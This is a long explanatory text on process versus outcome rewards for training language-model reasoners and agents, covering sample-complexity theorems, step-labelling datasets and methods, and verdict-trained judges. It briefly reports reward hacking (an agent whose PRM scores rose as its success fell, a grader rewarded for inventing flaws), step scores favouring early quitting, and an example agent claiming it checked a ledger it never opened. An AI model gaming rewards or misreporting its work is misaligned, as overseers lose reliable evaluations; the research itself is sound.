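Sampling continuations from a step is another way to get step scores from outcomes. An action's *Q-value* is the expected result of taking it and then following the policy. The action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the policy's average result when starting from the state before the action. It is similar to the advantage in GRPO but applies to a single step.

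Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, while Q-values can lead training to a worse one. To see why, suppose that in a version of the refund task, the current agent always opens the order page and answers from it, which gives the right verdict 60% of the time. If it opened the ledger, it would always misread it. An agent that opened the ledger and read it correctly would always be right.

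| Route | Q-values | Sum | Advantages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the ledger, then read it correctly | 0, then 1 | 1 | −0.6, then +1 | +0.4 |
| Open the order page, then answer from it | 0.6, then 0.6 | 1.2 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

Adding up Q-values favours the order page because it counts the page's 60% chance of success twice. The advantages add up to exactly the improvement over the current agent, from 60% to 100%. The problem arises when training adds up Q-values as rewards, so it doesn't rule out using them to choose among finished solutions.

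### The price of outcome labels

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the cost of outcome labels more precisely. Step rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so a total can be as high as $H$. The label may be noisy, provided that it stays between 0 and $H$ and equals the trajectory's true total on average. Their method estimates step rewards and policy values together and is pessimistic about actions that the recordings cover poorly. It needs about

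$$\frac{H^4\, C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Besides coverage of $\pi^*$ and independent trajectories, the guarantee requires that the candidate reward functions include the true one. The candidate value functions must also be rich enough to represent the value of every policy considered, and must still be rich enough after a one-step update under any candidate reward.

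Ren and Xie also proved that no method can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in general, even when $C_{\text{step}}$ is at most 2. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards, from earlier work, is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. They conclude that the price of outcome labels is one extra factor of the horizon. (The $H^3$ in the result of Jia and colleagues is on a different scale, with totals between 0 and 1. On that scale the $H^4$ becomes $H^2$.)

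The lower bound comes from a deliberately simple task. There is one state per step, both actions lead to the same next state, and the recorded policy picks between them at random. One action is slightly better than the other at every step. If there are 20 steps and the average reward is 0.55 for the better action and 0.45 for the worse one, the best trajectory has an expected total of 11 and the worst has 9. The learner sees only a label that is either 20 or 0, and the chance of a 20 is the total divided by 20. Switching one action from worse to better raises that chance by only 0.005, for instance from 0.510 to 0.515.

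A difference of 0.005 equals one standard error after about 40,000 trajectories. If each step had its own yes/no label, with a 55% or 45% chance of "yes", the difference would be 0.1 and would equal one standard error after about 100 trajectories. There is nothing to explore here and no uncertainty about what an action leads to, so the extra trajectories are needed only because a single label covers all 20 steps.

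On this task the ratio is 400, or $H^2$. This is more than the single factor of $H$ in the headline result because that result compares worst cases, and the worst case for step rewards is a different task. Much of the extra data is also needed because the label is coarse. With exact totals, the averaging method from the 20-choice example would again work with about 400 trajectories. A right-or-wrong verdict is closer to the coarse label than to an exact total.

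The comparison also changes if the cost comes from labels. Step supervision with $H$ labels on each of $H^3$ trajectories needs $H^4$ labels, the same number as outcome supervision with one label on each of $H^4$ trajectories.

### When every step must be right

Both of these offline results are for outcomes that average to a sum. Ren and Xie also analysed the all-or-nothing case, where the outcome is the *product* of step rewards that are each 0 or 1. They proved that any offline learner with $n$ recorded random attempts must, for some right sequence, lose at least

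$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

in expected success probability. With 20 choices and 262,144 recorded attempts, that is still a loss of at least one eighth. $C_{\text{step}}$ is only 2 in this task, so good coverage of steps doesn't help.

They explain that the outcome hides almost all differences between steps. Two answer keys that disagree on all 20 choices give different outcomes for only two of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. Ren and Xie measure this loss by dividing the average squared difference between two sets of step rewards by the average squared difference between the outcomes they produce. In this example, the ratio exceeds 10 million. They show that learning remains feasible for some outcomes that are not sums of step rewards, if the scoring rule is known, has a suitable step-by-step form and keeps this ratio and a related one small.

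Ren and Xie point out that reward models for mathematics effectively use the all-or-nothing rule, since a solution counts as sound only if every step is correct. Many verdicts fall somewhere in between, because an agent can recover from some mistakes or reach the right verdict despite them. The difficulty also depends on how good the policy is at the start. A policy that already gets each of the 20 choices right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts ($0.9^{20}$), and its $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about 8. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero could already solve some competition problems before it was trained on final answers.

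### Learning while collecting the data

Agents in reinforcement learning usually generate their own trajectories, which is called *online* learning. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked when this is feasible with outcome rewards. Since there are no recordings to cover anything, they use a property of the task called *coverability*:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{q} \max_{\pi,h,s,a} \frac{p_\pi(h,s,a)}{q(h,s,a)}.$$

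Here $q(h,s,a)$ is the share of a dataset's step-$h$ records that show action $a$ in state $s$. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is therefore the step coverage that the best possible dataset would give for all policies under consideration. The learner doesn't need to have this dataset or know what it contains. In the 20-choice task, with position as the state, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 2.

Chen and colleagues proved that about $C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, where $d$ is roughly the number of parameters in the reward and value functions. The result assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. As in the offline case, the candidate functions must also include the true rewards and the best policy's values, and be rich enough for one-step updates. The bound is about a factor of $H$ larger than the one for a comparable method with step rewards.

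Their algorithm is optimistic. Among all combinations of step rewards and values, it favours one that predicts a high total reward while still fitting the data, then tries the policy that is best under that combination. If the prediction was too high, the new data are evidence against the combination.

The optimism has to apply to the rewards as well. The recipe of fitting step rewards first and then choosing a policy, which works on recorded data, can fail online. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, where only the choice between A and B at the second step matters:

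| Step rewards | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Choosing B gives a total of 0.39 under both explanations, so the learner can't distinguish them from that result. If it settles on the rival explanation, it believes B is better and keeps choosing B. Trying A once would give a total of 0.40 and refute the rival, which predicts 0.38, but the learner never tries it. The optimistic algorithm does, because A's total is 0.40 under the true rewards. The loss is only 0.01 here, but it remains however much more data the learner collects by choosing B.

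Chen and colleagues also proved that step rewards can be exponentially better. Their task has just two steps, and the learner knows in advance where each action leads. At the first step it picks one of many directions in a $d$-dimensional space, and one of those directions, $v$, is the hidden target. Let $x$ be the inner product of the chosen direction and $v$, which is 1 for the target and at most $b$ for every other direction, with $b$ below 1. The average rewards of the two steps are

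$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\max(x-b,\,0) + x + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1-x).$$

Each step reward on its own shows how close the choice was to the target. When the rewards are added, the $x$ terms cancel and leave $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(x-b,0)$. With $b = \tfrac{2}{3}$, the target has an average total of 0.78, and every other direction has the same average, 0.67, however close it is to the target. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough with step rewards, but with outcomes alone, any method that comes within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least 3/4 needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially in $d$. For $d = 100$, the construction allows about 640 million directions.

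This is consistent with the favourable theorem. Different policies can pick different directions at the first step, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ equals the number of directions and the bound is useless. With step rewards, the learner doesn't have to try every direction.

### What a poor explorer lacks

The favourable offline results assume that the data already contain the good behaviour, at least as individual steps. The online result drops that assumption but requires low coverability and an algorithm designed to try whatever might lead to high reward. GRPO with an outcome reward guarantees neither good behaviour in the data nor this kind of exploration, because it learns from the agent's own rollouts. If an agent opens the ledger in 1% of its rollouts, 85% of groups of 16 contain no rollout that opened it, and GRPO can't learn from those groups that opening it helps.

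Step rewards don't fully solve this, since nobody can score a step the agent never took. Jia and colleagues note that even with step rewards, the number of trajectories needed offline grows with $C_{\text{step}}$ in the worst case. Step rewards can still give the agent credit for opening the ledger in a rollout that later goes wrong, which matters when finding evidence and using it depend on each other.

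Interactive tasks can also have poor step coverage. In the 20-choice task, every attempt reaches the last choice, whatever the agent chose in the first 19, but in an investigation, an agent may need the transaction number from one record before it can look up the next. If 20 records form such a chain and the agent picks the right one half the time at each step, it opens the last record about once in a million attempts, and $C_{\text{step}}$ is itself $2^{20}$. Feedback on each choice would still help an agent that collects its own data, because it could learn the first choice, then the second, and so on.

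### What the theorems leave out

Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a basic shortage of information. That is possible, but the theorems are about how much data is needed in principle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their general algorithm requires a computationally inefficient optimisation. None of the three papers analyses GRPO.

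The theorems also assume that the total reward is the goal. Part of the PRMs' lead in mathematics came from solutions with right answers but unsound steps. If soundness is part of the goal, labels based on the final answer are biased as well as noisy, and the theorems' guarantees don't cover that case.

The comparisons also make a generous assumption about step labels, that they are correct or at least correct on average. Real step scores can be wrong in a consistent direction, as when PRMs marked down harmless trial and error in data analysis. Collecting more scores doesn't remove this kind of error. The theorem on advantages allows for inaccurate scores, but its guarantee weakens quickly. With 20 steps, a coverage number of 2 and a typical error of 0.01 per step score, it permits a loss of up to 0.57 when the highest possible total is 1.

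## Why are step labels costly?

Labelling a mathematics solution as right or wrong costs almost nothing when a program can compare the answer with a key. Steps have no such key, because two sound solutions to the same problem may not share a single line, so a person or a model has to read each step. This is expensive for three reasons. First, a ten-step solution needs up to ten judgments, while its answer needs one. Second, only somebody who can follow the work can find the mistake in it. Third, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct step. In the refund task, for example, the support chat turns out to be misleading, but a sensible agent might well start there. Two skilled reviewers could disagree about whether opening it was a good step, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

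### How people labelled 800,000 steps

PRM800K is the dataset of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for their PRM. It has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels, but the researchers dropped those used as quality checks and those from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete. If each usable label took 30 seconds, which is only a guess, the usable labels took about 6,700 hours in total.

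The work also took mathematical skill. Before the main phase, each labeller answered 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers later mixed more test questions into the ordinary work to identify labellers whose quality was slipping. Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, which sometimes helped them clear up their misunderstandings. They didn't see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

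The neutral label saved some work because a labeller could move on from a doubtful step without resolving it, and the researchers could decide later whether to count such steps as right or wrong. Labelling also stopped at the first negative step. If the first error is in step 4 of 12, the labeller makes 4 judgments instead of 12, and doesn't have to decide whether step 9 is "correct" when it rests on a false premise. Lightman and colleagues point out that this keeps the work close to that of a careful outcome label. Without an answer key, a person deciding whether a solution is right has to look for the first mistake anyway.

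The researchers also chose which solutions to label. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current best PRM, and sent labellers the highest-ranked solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labelling it is more informative than labelling one with an obvious error. They retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round. Only 13% of the solutions from this phase ended in a right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because most wrong solutions begin with some sound steps.

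Repeating the collection without this selection, to measure how much it helped, would have cost too much, so the researchers tested it in their small-scale experiments, with the large PRM in place of the labellers. They estimated that matching the results from selected solutions would take about 2.6 times as many random ones. Of the selected solutions, 80% were convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The method depends on known final answers, since the researchers need them to tell which solutions are wrong.

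In an earlier, less successful phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. The alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions had many reasonable steps but got little closer to an answer. This phase supplied only about 5% of the labels.

### Labels from repeated continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without human labellers. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimated it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running a random process many times and counting the results. To label one step, their method does the following:

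1. It cuts the solution off after that step.
2. A language model, the *completer*, continues from there to a final answer $N$ times.
3. A program compares the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$.
4. The program turns the results into a label.

The label can be hard or soft:

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

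If 3 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

Labelling steps by sampling continuations shifts the work from people to computers. For 10,000 solutions of 10 steps each, with 8 continuations per step, the completer writes 10,000 × 10 × 8 = 800,000 continuations. If each continuation is as long as the steps it replaces, the average is 4.5 steps, so the completer writes 3.6 million steps to label 100,000. Labelling the same solutions by their final answers takes 10,000 comparisons and no new text. Wang and colleagues listed the computation as a limitation, although they considered it much cheaper than human labelling.

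Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions, using 8 continuations per step. In reinforcement learning, a process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for an outcome reward model (ORM). On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the PRM and 31.3% with the ORM. These results support rewarding steps even when only the final answer matters and the step labels themselves come from final answers.

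### Searching for the first error

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation with a method named OmegaPRM. A PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first error, so it is enough to find that error, and a binary search does this without testing every step. Suppose a solution has eight steps and a wrong answer:

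| Continue from the end of | Continuations that succeed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 25% | Steps 1 to 4 are sound, so the error comes later |
| Step 6 | 50% | Steps 5 and 6 are sound, so the error is in step 7 or 8 |
| Step 7 | 0% | The first error is in step 7 |

With 8 continuations per test, this takes 24 continuations instead of 64. In general, a solution of $M$ steps with $k$ continuations per test needs about $k \log_2 M$ continuations instead of $kM$. If all 10,000 ten-step solutions had wrong answers, four tests each would be enough, so the total would be at most 320,000 continuations instead of 800,000.

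OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and uses them again. Some fail even though they began from a promising point, and each of these is a new solution with an error to find. The method favours them with the score

$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-m} \cdot 0.9^{\,\ell/500},$$

where $m$ is the share of continuations from the starting point that succeed and $\ell$ is the length of the failed one in tokens. A failed continuation of 500 tokens scores 0.84 if 90% of the attempts from the same point succeed, and 0.48 if only 10% do. (A separate bonus directs the search to points it has seldom visited.) The aim is the same as in PRM800K, to spend the effort on convincing mistakes.

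With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels with OmegaPRM and 200,000 by testing every step, a 75-fold difference. They divided solutions into about 16 pieces, so binary search needs about four tests instead of 16, which can explain only a small part of the difference. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from reusing continuations. Labels on solutions that share a beginning are less informative than the same number of labels on unrelated solutions. The researchers kept 1.5 million labels for training.

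The accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when a process reward model (PRM) trained on OmegaPRM's automatic labels weighted a vote among 64 solutions, but an unweighted vote already reached 67.2%. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 67.6% in the same test, so the automatic labels did slightly better.

### Promising steps and correct steps

Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of future success, which depends on the completer as well as the step. Suppose a solution contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. If the completer corrects the multiplication, the wrong step gets a good label. On a hard problem, a sound first step gets a bad label if the completer can't finish the rest.

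Running more continuations doesn't fix both errors. Say the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, and succeeds from a certain sound step on a harder problem 5% of the time. The chances of a wrong hard label are then:

| Continuations | Wrong step labelled "correct" | Sound step labelled "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |

Soft labels don't help here either, because with enough continuations they approach 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the sound one, ranking the wrong step higher. *Math-Shepherd* contains a real example of the trade-off. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, hard labels based on 4 continuations were right 86% of the time. The hard labels became less accurate as the number of continuations grew, apparently because more wrong steps passed as correct.

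In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much this matters by training PRMs on labels from three sources. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero. They also used each PRM to choose among eight solutions per problem and counted how many of the chosen solutions had the right final answer.

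| Source of the labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | F1, average of four sets | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The process reward model (PRM) trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best on easy problems and by far the worst on the hardest ones. Comparing Monte Carlo labels with the labelling model's labels better isolates the effect of the labelling method, because both methods labelled the same solutions. PRM800K contains different solutions, so its lead could partly come from the solutions rather than the labels.

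The last column reverses the ranking, although the differences are small and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three PRMs. A PRM used to choose among solutions is scored on whether the chosen answer is right, so overlooking faulty steps in a solution with a right answer doesn't lower its score. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand and found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 3.8% of the errors and one trained on PRM800K found 38.2%. This helps explain why Luo and colleagues and the Math-Shepherd team both saw automatic labels outperform PRM800K, because they compared the PRMs by how often they led to right final answers.

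Some PRMs had in effect become ORMs. In four published models, more than 40% of the chosen solutions had their lowest score at the final step, which usually states the answer. Monte Carlo labels also change how step scores should be combined. Each estimate already accounts for possible later errors, so multiplying the estimates counts the same risks repeatedly. For PRMs trained on such labels, the last step's score alone worked better than the product.

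Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the labelling model put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the labelling model's judgments. The filter improves the labels, but it requires running both methods and discarding most of the results.

### Labels from a stronger model

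A model that labels steps directly doesn't need to write continuations or know the right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave such a model a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, and told it to check the paragraphs in order and stop at the first error. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, notes that Monte Carlo labels can still be worse than those from model judges or humans.

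Labelling instructions can also ask for separate ratings of different qualities of a step. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), GPT-5.6 first rates a step's validity as valid, a minor issue or invalid, then its progress as substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful, before giving a final label. For example, a line that restates the problem is valid but makes minimal progress. Separate ratings make the definition of a good step more explicit, but somebody still has to choose the categories and decide how to combine them. A PRM trained on the labels may also inherit the labelling model's consistent mistakes.

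### What interaction adds

Continuing from a step is harder when the step is an action. In mathematics, the model completing the solution needs only the text so far. An agent's environment has to return to the same state before each continuation, which may be impossible if the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. Even when the environment can be reset, the same action can have different results.

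Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, worked around this in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent attempted each task many times from the start. When several attempts shared the same history and next action, their average result became the label for that action. Three rounds of 10,000 attempts, each followed by retraining, raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. However, the PRM was reliable only for behaviour similar to what it had learned from. When the agent trained for too long against a PRM built from 10,000 attempts, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. A live customer-service system would offer fewer chances than a game to replay the same situation.

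Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProcessBench* that human labelling becomes harder too. They took 200 tasks from four benchmarks covering multi-document questions, web research, tool use and customer service. Five models attempted each task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Two experts independently labelled each trajectory. All the experts had passed a test and had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models.

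The labels are +1 for a step that is correct and advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step with little or no clear effect, and −1 for a step that is incorrect or harmful. An error-propagation rule then extends the −1 to every later step that depends on the mistake, until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task. An agent in the refund task might produce these labels:

| Step | Label |
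|---|---|
| Opens the order page, which shows "refunded" | +1 |
| States that the payment ledger confirms the refund, without having opened it | −1 |
| Drafts a reply that tells the customer the money has arrived | −1 |
| Opens the ledger, finds the reversal and withdraws the draft | +1 |

The rule settles disagreements about steps like the draft, which would be reasonable if the claim before it were true. But an agent can recover from an error, so the experts couldn't stop at the first one as the PRM800K labellers did. They had to follow the trajectory to its end and track which steps depended on which.

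The two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two reported figures imply a $p_e$ of about 53%, so the experts achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. They resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion.

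The experts had help in reaching this agreement. Pilot studies had shown that the tasks were confusing, so the researchers gave them official solutions and the labels of three strong language models as references. The final human labels matched those of the individual models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which suggests that the experts didn't simply copy them. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the originals on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the references mainly made the work easier. The drop from 89.1% is modest, but the models' labels may still have influenced the experts somewhat.

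### Exploration and early quitting

The neutral label keeps agents from losing credit for necessary trial and error. If an agent tries a valid web address and the page is down, the step gets 0, but repeated attempts at the same address without any change eventually get −1. The boundary is hard to place because the value of a search often becomes clear only later, while the models being tested are instructed to judge each step by what the agent knew at the time.

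Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as step labellers. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6% of the human labels but correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8% of trajectories. Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Models had difficulty separating acceptable exploration from wasteful repetition. They also tended to label steps too generously, often giving neutral steps a +1. Using such labels as rewards could reinforce searches that contribute nothing.

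Step scores can also overrate an agent that gives up. Of the five agents, the one with the lowest success rate had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. Suppose one agent takes two correct steps, makes a mistake and quits, while another takes six correct steps, makes a mistake and then takes five more steps that are wrong because they depend on it. The second agent got further, but only 50% of its steps are correct, compared with 67% of the first agent's, so a reward based on the average step score would favour quitting.

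Step labels were still useful alongside verdicts. On web-research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, Fan and colleagues had models choose among eight trajectories per task, either by predicting which had succeeded or by making that prediction first and then using step labels to choose among the likely successes:

| Model that judged the trajectories | Predicted success only | With step labels added |
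|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% |

All five models did better with step labels, though some gains are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 53 tasks, which would make Gemini 3 Flash's gain a single task. A perfect choice would have reached 77.4%.

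The definition of a correct step affected these results as much as the choice of model did. When the models judged each step separately, without the error-propagation rule, the thinking version of DeepSeek fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, while the ordinary version of DeepSeek rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only if the model can reliably follow an error through later steps.

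### Have cheap, strong models ended the problem?

The price of step labels has fallen sharply. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 costs $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items to find the first wrong step, where an item is a whole task with all its steps. A small specialised model that scores every step costs $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 items. At those rates, processing 75,000 items, the number of solutions in PRM800K, would cost about $800 to $2,000 with Claude and $5 to $55 with the small model.

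Models have also become better at judging steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and colleagues list ProcessBench scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4 and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 without any PRM training, while the small PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. For agents' turns, *ClawTrack* (2026) found a correlation of 0.912 and a kappa of 0.851 between Claude Opus 4.8's scores and the average scores of human experts. The 65.8% from *AgentProcessBench* is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, since it comes from older ones.

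The objection, then, is largely right about volume, and for many tasks a model can now supply the expertise too. It is weaker when it comes to defining a good step. In *ClawTrack*, the model and the experts worked from the same task-specific scoring guides. Their agreement, measured on just 50 turns, shows that a model can apply a detailed definition of a good step, but somebody had to settle that definition first. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, illustrates the work involved. For each of hundreds of steps, a judge must determine which of tens of subgoals the step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances it. The developers had to experiment extensively with the judge's design and compare the results with human labels.

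Developers also need trusted labels to find out whether a cheap judge works on a new kind of task. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, people spent roughly 800 hours producing and checking verdicts on whole trajectories. Labelling individual steps would have taken longer.

Annotators can cover more steps with the same effort if they supply a reference instead of labels. For *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search images, one annotator recorded how a person would investigate each question. A model then judges the agent's steps against that record, which is reused for every attempt in every training run. The annotator's work therefore grows with the number of questions, not the number of steps the agent takes. In a quicker version, the annotator only marks the part of the image that contains the final evidence, which takes about ten seconds per question. Other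 methods use no step labels and either compute rewards from the evidence an agent retrieves or train a judge on its verdicts alone.

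## Can a judge rewarded only for its verdicts learn to check steps?

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can learn to check steps in mathematics if it writes out its reasoning and already has some skill at checking work. The gains are smaller for agents' trajectories. When a judge only has to pick the better of two responses, rewarding its verdicts can make its reasoning worse.

A judge that spots the line where a solution goes wrong will usually reject the solution, so careful checking should produce more correct verdicts and more reward. Fan and colleagues tested this with TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), a method that requires no step labels, only a record of whether each solution reached the right answer.

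### How TIPS works

The judge receives a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. It writes out its reasoning about the solution, labels every paragraph 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and then gives a verdict on the answer. Its instructions are to give 0 to any paragraph that relies on an earlier mistake. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the paragraph labels.

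Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, the verdict's reward also reinforces the reasoning and the paragraph labels. TIPS uses the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the judge grades the solution about 0 raised to an enormous power, where the error is in the second of three paragraphs, and produces these four responses:

| Response | Paragraph labels | Verdict on the answer | Reward | Advantage |
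|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error in the second paragraph | 1, 0, 0 | Wrong | 1 | +0.5 |
| Rejects the sound first paragraph | 0, 0, 0 | Wrong | 1 | +0.5 |
| Overlooks the error | 1, 1, 1 | Right | 0 | −0.5 |
| Overlooks the error | 1, 1, 1 | Right | 0 | −0.5 |

The second response earns as much as the first, although it puts the error in the wrong place. Shao and colleagues saw the same weakness in their proof grader, which could earn full reward while inventing flaws. TIPS relies on such luck not lasting over many solutions. If half the solutions are sound, a judge that catches 80% of real errors and never invents one gives the right verdict 90% of the time, while a judge that rejects paragraphs at random is right only half the time. Training should therefore favor careful checking, unless the judge has an easier way to get the verdict right, such as solving the problem itself and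 comparing answers.

### What a right verdict guarantees about the reasoning

Fan and colleagues derived a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps. It uses *entropy* as a measure of uncertainty, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a result that is certain has 0. Let $D$ be the correct verdict, $Y$ the correct step labels, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. Then

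$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the amount of uncertainty about the step labels that the reasoning removes. On the right are three quantities:

- $H(D \mid R)$ is the difficulty of the verdict, meaning how uncertain it is before the judge starts to reason.
- $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for wrong verdicts. If the judge is wrong with probability $p$, it equals $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.
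- $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the judge knew the correct label of every step.

The proof first shows that if the verdict was uncertain before the reasoning and is usually right after it, the reasoning must have supplied information about the verdict. It then shows that the part of this information unrelated to the steps can't exceed the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the step labels are known. The rest must be information about the steps.

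Suppose the difficulty is 0.9 bits and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which gives a penalty of 0.469 bits. If knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.469 − 0.1 = 0.331 bits about them. If it leaves 0.5 bits, the lower bound is −0.069 bits, which guarantees nothing because information can't be negative.

The last quantity measures the *step-outcome link*, which is how far the correctness of the visible steps determines whether the result is right. Data from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give a rough idea of its size in mathematics. For this test of finding the first wrong step, experts checked 3,400 solutions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones:

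| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step | Uncertainty left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 0.11 bits |
| MATH | 18.8% | 0.37 bits |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.53 bits |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 0.70 bits |

The last column is calculated from their counts. In Omni-MATH, for example, 759 of 1,000 solutions have a faulty step, and 259 of those still reach the right answer. Among the 759 faulty solutions, the verdict has 0.93 bits of uncertainty, and averaging over all 1,000 solutions gives 0.70. These are upper limits, because the position of the error and the text of the solution can reduce the uncertainty further. Still, the link clearly weakens as the problems get harder. With a difficulty of 0.9 bits and 10% wrong verdicts, the guarantee under these limits would be 0.06 bits for MATH, and there would be none for the two harder sets.

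The guarantee is also too weak to show that a judge can locate errors. A verdict with two possible values has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the formula can guarantee at most 1 bit of information about the steps. Finding the first error among eight equally likely positions takes 3 bits. Reasoning that revealed only that there was a mistake somewhere could satisfy the inequality, so experiments are needed to determine whether verdict rewards teach a judge to find the mistake.

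### Two earlier ways to get step scores from outcomes

In 2022, an ORM trained on final answers agreed better with human step labels than with its own training labels, an early hint that a judge can learn to check steps from outcomes alone. Researchers then set out to extract step scores from outcome-trained models. The two methods closest to TIPS are ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV, and neither involves written reasoning.

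Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, built ImplicitPRM from two language models. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, while the other, $\pi_\theta$, learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. The score of a solution $y$ is

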